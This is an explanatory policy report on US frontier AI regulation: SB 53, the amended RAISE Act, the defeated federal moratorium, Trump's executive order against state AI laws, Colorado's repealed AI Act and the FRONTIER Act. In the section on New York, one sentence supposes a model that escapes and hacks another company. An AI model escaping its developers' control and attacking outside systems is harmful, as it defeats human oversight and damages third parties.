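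An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required every large developer, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether it had substantially followed its safety protocol. The auditor would have sent a summary to the attorney general within 30 days of finishing the audit. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill. Audits would have made it much harder for a developer to ignore its protocol, though they would not have forced it to write a stronger one. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required audits.

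Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system for testing and assessing models and must ensure that serious incidents are reported to it. They know the system well, though some have ties to it. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

Starting on 1 January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general to produce one on whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, but a total of zero incidents for 2026 would still show, given the events of that summer, that the law's definition of an incident is too narrow or that companies aren't reporting.

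Changing the definition would take a new statute. Earlier drafts let the attorney general update the law's key definitions. The final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend updates, which the legislature can ignore, according to *California’s SB 53* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data and technology policy.

### How the RAISE Act changed before it began

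New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The June bill was considerably stricter than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. It also set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

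Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. New York governors often sign a bill's original text after such an agreement, and the legislature then passes the changes as a "chapter amendment" in its next session. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, it passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

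The amendment brought the law close to SB 53. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, so a large developer now mainly has to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also replaced the June bill's test for a large developer, which was based on spending on computing power, with California's test of revenue above $500 million.

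This two-stage process produced conflicting guides to the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in December that Hochul had signed a revised version "narrower and less punitive" than the June bill. That correctly described the agreement, but the revised text did not become law until March. FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* lists the ban on unreasonably risky releases among the law's requirements, but only the original text contained that ban.

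The amended RAISE Act has been enacted but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so no developer had to comply with it during the summer's incidents. The June bill would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed it. Any guide that gives that date, or treats the law as in force in 2026, is out of date.

The loss of the release ban matters more than the lower fines. The ban was the only part of either state's law that would have set a standard for the model itself rather than for the company's paperwork. It would have been hard to apply, because nobody knows how to measure an "unreasonable" chance of a disaster that has never happened, and developers would have complained that they couldn't know in advance whether a release was legal. But courts regularly decide what is reasonable in negligence cases, and a developer that knew its model had failed the company's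 own tests for weapons risks would have had good reason to fear that releasing it was illegal.

### What New York adds

The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to FRB Law, the period starts when the developer learns of the incident or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If a developer discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027, its New York report is due by noon on 4 March and its California report by 16 March. The "reasonable belief" wording also makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by keeping an internal investigation open.

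The faster deadline will help only with events that count as incidents. New York's amended law closely follows California's approach, so a model that escapes and hacks another company without hurting anyone may not count as an incident there either.

The most important difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will receive developers' reports and can write rules to carry out the law, so it may be able to require more detailed reports by regulation. In California, legislators would have to pass a new statute to make SB 53's reports more detailed. The New York office can also charge large developers fees to cover its costs, which makes it less likely to run short of staff, as the EU's AI Office has.

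New York's financial regulator also has experience examining powerful companies that would prefer to avoid outside oversight. The office's new staff will still have to learn about frontier models, and its rules can't go beyond what the legislature authorised, so it couldn't bring back the release ban, for example.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
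| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Safety framework | Company writes, publishes and follows it | Company writes, publishes and follows it |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | No, removed in March 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
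| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Yes |
| Fees on developers | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force but untested | Enacted but not yet in force |

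### Illinois and the states still without a law

Illinois joined California and New York in mid-2026 by enacting a frontier law that drew on theirs, according to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies the bill as S.B. 315. Like the other two laws, it aims to reduce catastrophic risk from the most capable models.

AEI counted only these three states in late October 2026. Its list does not include Michigan, Utah or Massachusetts. CSIS mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on published safety frameworks, but bills are not binding. Michigan's bill came before Illinois's. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named it one of the three most significant state bills on frontier AI, alongside SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

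Laws in just three states may affect the whole country. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company in San Francisco can't avoid it without giving up New York customers. KPMG suggests that the similar state laws could become a "de facto" national standard. A developer is unlikely to write a different safety framework for each state, and once its staff have to prepare an incident report for New York within 72 hours, they have little reason to take the 15 days California allows.

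## How was the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws defeated?

States can enforce frontier AI laws such as SB 53 partly because Congress rejected a plan to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a softened version of the ban from the bill. The fight was much closer than that vote suggests, and the ban's supporters tried again later that year.

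### What the House clause would have stopped

For ten years, no state, city or county could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Existing laws would have stayed on the books, but officials couldn't have used them. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), from a group that opposed the clause, reproduces the text and lists state rules it would have reached:

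- algorithmic bias in hiring and housing
- deepfakes in political campaigns
- automated decisions in healthcare and insurance
- AI surveillance
- disclosure of AI use to consumers
- data protection in AI systems.

The clause could also have halted some laws on online safety and age verification, according to Hogan Lovells' *US House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement of state AI*. The clause defined an automated decision system broadly enough to cover software that gives a score or recommendation to influence a human decision. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both unsigned at the time, regulate AI models directly, so the clause would have covered them too.

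One exception allowed states to enforce provisions that carry a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it shortly before the vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The exception would not have covered SB 53, which relies on civil penalties.

The other exception was for laws that make AI easier to deploy, for example by speeding up permits, and that don't impose special requirements or unreasonable fees on AI. The clause also mentioned "generally applicable" laws that treat AI like other technology, but it joined all these conditions with "and". Under a literal reading, a law had to meet every condition, so an ordinary consumer-protection law that restricted AI would not have qualified because its main purpose was not to make AI easier to deploy.

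Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in competing with China. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. A single standard makes sense for a model sold in every state, but the clause contained no federal standard, so it would have replaced 50 sets of rules with almost none.

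### Fitting a ban into a budget bill

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes if a minority tries to block them, and Republicans had only 53 seats. A budget "reconciliation" bill needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that aren't about the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, an official who advises on procedure, says which provisions break the rule, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

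A ban on enforcing state laws would probably have broken the Byrd Rule. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money.

1. On 5 June Cruz's committee released a version tied to a $42.45 billion programme that pays for broadband in the states. The bill would add $500 million to the programme, and states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funding. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that the link to spending made the parliamentarian's approval more likely.
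2. The parliamentarian cleared the provision over the weekend of 21 June. The text now called it a "temporary pause" instead of a moratorium, according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025).
3. Democrats and outside observers objected that the wording could still put the whole $42 billion at risk, and the parliamentarian reopened her review. By 27 June she had decided that the pause could stay only if the condition applied to the new $500 million alone, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported.
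4. On 30 June Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the latest wording could still affect all the money. Cruz denied it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

The wording of the last version, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), lends some support to Cantwell's argument. It bound only states that took some of the new money. But if one of those states then enforced an AI law, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text did not limit those funds to the new grant.

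Divided equally among 50 states, the new money came to about $10 million each, compared with about $850 million from the original programme. A state could therefore have put a far larger sum at risk by accepting the new money, but it could also have refused it and kept enforcing its laws. That option made the Senate version much weaker than the House ban.

### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican opponent of the moratorium. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent, with strong support from Nashville's country music industry. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, images and voices.

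These exemptions came with two conditions. The amendment listed the protected subjects as examples of "generally applicable" laws, so a law written specifically about AI might not have qualified. To be exempt, a law also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A company accused of cloning a singer's voice could have argued that the state's law imposed such a burden on its AI system, and a court would have had to decide whether it did.

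LawAI, a legal think tank, concluded that the amendment probably failed to protect the laws its drafters wanted to exempt. In a statement published by Senate Commerce Committee Democrats, the trade union federation AFL-CIO called the amendment "dangerously worse" than the original in one respect, because the burden test would also apply to long-standing common law, such as negligence law. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, however, argued that the deal simply named a few more exempt laws. The text fits the critics' reading better, since the burden test applied to every law on the list.

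Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Cantwell then proposed removing the whole section.

Cruz told the Senate that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily. Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested removing the section by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn insisted on a recorded vote, which took place after 4 a.m. on 1 July, according to *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025). Cruz voted to remove the section, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted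 to keep it.

### Why the margin overstates the opposition

All 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the pause, so removing it required four Republican votes. Three would have produced a tie, and a tied amendment fails. An amendment on school scholarships had failed 50 to 50 earlier in the same session.

After Blackburn left the deal, a reporter counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, and the conservative activist Mike Davis replied that there were more (Mowshowitz, 2025, *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*). If the reporter was right, the moratorium was one vote from defeat, and Cruz might still have saved it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned against the moratorium, also said that hours before the vote, it had looked as if the moratorium might survive.

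Once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and a recorded vote for it would have given opponents something to use against them at the next election. Senator Cruz said that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter at all. A senator could vote to remove the moratorium and still want to block state AI laws, as Cruz did.

The collapse shows that support for the moratorium was shallow. Few Republicans wanted it enough to endanger the tax cuts in the same bill, which passed the Senate 51 to 50 with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. The House had passed its version 215 to 214, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had since come out against the moratorium, so keeping it in the bill could have caused the whole package to fail.

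### What each part of the coalition contributed

Democrats provided most of the votes needed to defeat the moratorium but couldn't win alone, so the rest of the coalition mattered mainly for its influence on Republicans.

State officials opposed the ban early. Forty attorneys general came out against it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old Cruz Budget Reconciliation* (2025). So did 520 state legislators, 260 of them Republicans. A majority of Republican governors signed a letter opposing it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. The governors probably helped the ban's opponents most, because they let a Republican senator oppose it without appearing to side with Democrats.

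Conservative activists pressured the same senators. Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call the Senate about what he called an "AI amnesty". An Associated Press account in Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) gives much of the credit to this campaign by governors, think tanks and activists. Trump's public silence may have helped too. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) notes that he never said anything specific about the ban, so Republicans could oppose it without openly defying him.

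The influence of child-safety groups and musicians is the easiest to trace. Blackburn negotiated exemptions for both, but she left the deal within about a day, after advocacy groups said the exemptions wouldn't work. Common Sense Media gathered more than 60,000 signatures. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also wrote to senators. One was Megan Garcia, who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide.

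AI safety groups helped organise the opposition. Encode AI (2025), which campaigns for AI safety laws, was one of four leaders of a coalition of more than 140 organisations. Lawyers at LawAI explained in a 26 June memo how the moratorium could affect existing broadband funding. That memo may have changed nothing, since Arnold and Bullock (2025) acknowledged in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the parliamentarian might already have found the problem.

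Catastrophic risk from advanced AI seems to have played little part in the Republican revolt, though AI safety groups can fairly claim some credit for the campaign against the moratorium. Blackburn's speech before the vote was about children, performers and online privacy. Other Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

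### The second attempt, in the defence bill

In November 2025 Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a push to block some state AI laws through the annual defence bill. By then California had enacted SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature. People familiar with the talks said the aim was to stop regulation in those two states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

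The Byrd Rule doesn't apply to the defence bill, so Congress could have used it to override state laws directly, without a link to broadband money. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven from outside the Republican party even if every Republican voted for it.

Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed the plan. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* describes a coalition much like the one from the summer, with parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers. MacKenzie wrote it for ARI, which campaigned against the measure, so it emphasises the coalition's role. The 60-vote requirement may have mattered just as much.

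On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that Republicans were looking at other places. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported that the provision's exact wording was still unknown that day. MeriTalk reported that the final bill left the provision out despite Trump's support. Congress never held a recorded vote on it, so it is not known how close this attempt came to passing. Later that month Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws.

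### How much the defeat was worth

Neither defeat compelled any company to act. They mattered because they let state laws survive, and how much they mattered depends on which version of the moratorium might otherwise have passed.

The House version would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53 until July 2035, but the Byrd Rule made it unlikely to become law in that form. Under the five-year version, California was rich enough that it could easily have turned down roughly $10 million and enforced SB 53 anyway, though poorer states might have taken the money. Saying that the 99 to 1 vote saved SB 53 therefore overstates its effect, although a federal pause would have given the bill's opponents a new argument while the legislature was still debating it.

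The defence bill attracted less attention but may have been the greater danger to state frontier AI laws. California could not have avoided a direct federal override by refusing a grant. An override could have made SB 53 unenforceable before it took effect, and New York's governor would have had much less reason to sign the RAISE Act that December.

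## Can state AI laws survive federal challenge?

After Congress left state AI laws alone in 2025, President Trump tried to weaken them by executive order. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed government lawyers to sue states and threatened the states' broadband funding. By late November 2026, the order had led to no court ruling against a state AI law. But Colorado had replaced its main AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original. A bipartisan bill in the House would also override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

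### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution puts federal law above state law, so federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject, as the House's 2025 moratorium would have done.

Courts can also find preemption where Congress wrote no such clause. Federal law overrides a state rule if a company can't obey both, or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, a state couldn't make developers publish incident reports that a federal statute told them to keep secret. Less often, courts decide that Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that states can't regulate it too. These arguments are weak against SB 53 for now, because Congress has passed no frontier safety law for it to conflict with.

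Even where Congress has not acted, its constitutional power over interstate commerce also limits state laws. Courts strike down those that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than they benefit anyone. Such a burden is hard to prove. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. SB 53 treats developers in Seattle and San Francisco alike, so a challenger would probably have to prove that the law places an excessive burden on interstate trade.

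An executive order can't override state AI laws on its own, because neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president a general power to cancel state laws. A federal agency's rule can preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. Four days after Trump signed his order, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order reflects this limit, since it also tells Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

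### What Executive Order 14365 set in motion

The order's text, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the attorney general and three agencies these main tasks:

| Task | Deadline | Possible effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws | 10 January 2026 | None unless a court agrees |
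| The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | None, but it picks targets for the other steps |
| The Commerce Department denies some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | The law stands, but keeping it costs the state money |
| The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Could preempt state reporting rules if the FCC has the authority |
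| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its own statute overrides state laws on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | None unless a court accepts the explanation |

The order made suing states over their AI laws a priority and gave these lawsuits a dedicated staff. The task force gave the Justice Department no new legal power, since it could already sue states.

The broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline both depend on the Commerce Department's list. The department had not published the list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared that spring.

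The threat to withhold broadband money covers "non-deployment" funds, which are what is left after a state has paid to build its networks. Congress considered a similar condition in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted to remove it. A state that lost money could therefore argue that the president had imposed a condition Congress had rejected. The drafters seem to have expected this argument, since the penalty applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

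The order also asks every agency to consider using its other grants in the same way. A state with an AI law that the administration opposes might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. If California signed one covering SB 53, the law would remain in statute, but the attorney general couldn't enforce it.

Under the order, the Commerce Department's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. This could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of disclosure duties. The order also names subjects that the advisers' bill should leave to the states. These include child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but not frontier safety.

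### The March framework and the FTC's theory

In a framework sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, the White House recommended preempting state laws on developers' liability, shielding developers from some lawsuits and not creating a new federal agency to write AI rules. The framework changed no law because it was only a request for legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) noted that a lack of consensus could doom the effort.

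The executive order set a March deadline for the FTC to explain when a state law that makes an AI model alter truthful answers would conflict with the ban on deceptive business practices that the FTC enforces. Almost four months late, on 1 July, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek public comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent of such a conflict. Colorado had already repealed the act before the vote.

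EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The policy statement was still a proposal, and even a final one would only set out the agency's view, which a judge could reject. The theory also has little to do with frontier safety, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act dictates a model's answers.

### Colorado's AI Act, from 2024 to its repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, dealt with discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, not catastrophic risk. It matters to California and New York because the Justice Department chose it for its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

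Colorado's AI act would have required companies to assess their systems' impact, adopt risk policies, make disclosures to the state's attorney general and prevent discriminatory results. The act was due to start on 1 February 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). In 2025 legislators couldn't agree on how to amend it, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case on 24 April. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, in two ways. The act made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races or sexes, and it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The announcement mentions neither preemption nor interstate commerce, the two grounds that the executive order names.

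On 27 April a magistrate judge issued an order on terms that xAI and Colorado's attorney general had agreed. xAI would wait to seek an injunction until the state had written rules for the act or its replacement, and the attorney general would not enforce the act until 14 days after the court ruled on the injunction request. Several summaries describe the order as blocking the law, but the judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

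Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado House passed it 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discriminatory results | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Disclosures to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice to people affected by an automated decision | Yes | Yes |
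| Explanation and human review after a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, in simpler form |
| Start date | 30 June 2026, after one delay | 1 January 2027 |

For its first three years, the new law also gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. The 2024 act counts as revoked, although it never took effect. Its replacement has been enacted but is not yet in force.

### Can a state lose a law without a judgment?

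Colorado replaced its stricter law before any court had ruled on it. It is less clear how much xAI's lawsuit contributed. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the replacement as following months of legal and political pressure, and legislators introduced the replacement bill 22 days after xAI sued.

But the retreat had begun much earlier. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes the new law to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses. In the autumn of 2025, Polis had set up a working group to rewrite the act, and he had supported the ten-year federal moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Even the sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called the old act "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The 30 June start date also put pressure on legislators to act in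 May. The lawsuit probably sped up the rewrite and weakened the side that wanted to keep more of the act, but a law like SB 26-189 might well have passed without it.

Colorado may still face legal challenges after replacing its AI Act with a narrower law. EPIC notes that the changes could make some or all of xAI's claims moot, but McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's case could delay the January start. The replacement also left other states without a precedent. A ruling for Colorado would have helped California defend its own law, and a ruling against it would at least have shown legislators what to avoid.

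The White House has also stopped a frontier AI bill without going to court. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It used the same 10^26 compute threshold as SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote the bill, and a House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

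The letter had no legal force, but Republican legislators had reason not to defy a Republican president. Fiefia doesn't seem to have suffered politically. In June he won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, though voters may have had little interest in AI.

### Has anyone sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act?

No publicly known lawsuit seeks to overturn SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The arguments against Colorado's law would not transfer easily to either one. Neither regulates discrimination, so the equal protection claim would not apply.

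A challenger would have a better chance arguing under the First Amendment that requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and risk assessments is compelled speech. xAI raised a free speech claim against Colorado. Courts usually give states more room to make businesses disclose facts than opinions. A model's release date is clearly a fact, but a judgement about how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion. Reports that go only to state officials would probably be easier to defend than published ones.

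A company can also challenge a law after the state tries to enforce it. If California's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a claim under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that the law is unconstitutional. That argument would be awkward to make because OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle the matter by passing a statute. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a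 law from preempting it.

Safety groups and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the draft. LawAI advised Congress not to pass it but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks and, on 23 July, introduced its frontier parts separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction".

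The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the bill goes well beyond SB 53. Large developers would have to pass an annual independent audit, and federal officials would set minimum requirements for their safety frameworks. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Theft of model weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.

The bill also defines a large developer differently from SB 53. A company needs revenue of only $50 million, but it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A start-up that earns $100 million and has spent $2 billion on AI development in that period would have only the lighter duties under SB 53 but most of the federal bill's duties.

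The very largest developers would also need a federally licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary renewed it. The secretary would have to give reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order, and the developer could appeal to a court. Anthropic had no such published procedure to rely on when it received Lutnick's letter in June.

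In exchange, section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- transparency about catastrophic risk
- third-party audits and independent verification
- incident reporting.

Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets, even though the clause uses the word "new" and SB 53 is already in force. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal act, so California's could still sue a developer, but under federal rules.

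### A ceiling or a floor

The July bill would bar states from demanding more than the federal law does in these three areas. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that called for "floor preemption" instead. State laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force, and the act would override weaker ones.

New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports shows the difference. The table compares two possible federal deadlines.

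| Federal deadline | With a ceiling | With a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Developers have 15 days, and New York can't enforce its deadline | New York can still require a report within 72 hours |
| 24 hours | Developers have 24 hours | Developers have 24 hours, because New York's rule is weaker |

If federal law sets only a minimum standard, the strictest state could in effect set the rule for the whole country. Safety advocates want this outcome, but developers hoped a national law would prevent it.

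With a floor, someone must also decide which law is more protective. New York has a short deadline, but its law may not cover a theft of model weights that injures nobody. The FRONTIER Act would cover that theft, perhaps with a longer deadline. Comparing the laws rule by rule would keep New York's deadline for the incidents its law covers, but comparing them as a whole could remove it, since the federal act is stricter in most other ways. Unless Congress specified which comparison to use, courts would spend years working it out.

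### One national standard or fifty?

The Trump administration, Obernolte and much of the technology industry want one national standard. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". This is the strongest argument for federal law, because a developer releases the same model everywhere, and only the federal government has the classified knowledge and the experts to judge whether that model could help someone build a weapon.

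The White House adds that 50 sets of rules would be hardest on start-ups. That may be true of laws on hiring or lending software, but it is a poor argument against SB 53, which places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The three state frontier laws also overlap heavily, although only Illinois requires third-party audits.

EPIC, safety groups such as ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, and many state legislators of both parties want states to keep their power to regulate AI. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" in June. He argued that states have protected the public from technology companies while Congress stalled. The 203 lawmakers, including Fiefia, feared that companies would use even a limited preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

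The states' case is strongest against the order and the March framework, which would remove state rules and put little in their place. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits nationwide and create emergency powers that no state has. But those powers would belong to the Commerce Department, and a secretary who disliked regulation could leave them unused. If a federal ceiling had stopped the states from acting, nobody could fill the gap. A federal floor would guard against this by letting states set stricter rules, though the rules would then be less uniform.

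### What the 2026 elections change

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. They will choose which bills reach a vote, so a broad ban on state AI laws, like the moratorium proposed in 2025, is now very unlikely to pass.

But they can't pass a national standard alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass. His executive order calls for a national law that forbids conflicting state laws, while Trahan's floor would protect the strictest state laws. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of government involved, and the elections have made that clearer.

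In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed the bill with the House committees that received it in July. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It will also compete with a framework for catastrophic AI risks that, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released in October. If the two parties can't agree, SB 53 will stay in force and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January as planned, but the federal audits and emergency powers won't exist.

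## What do China, South Korea and international treaties require?

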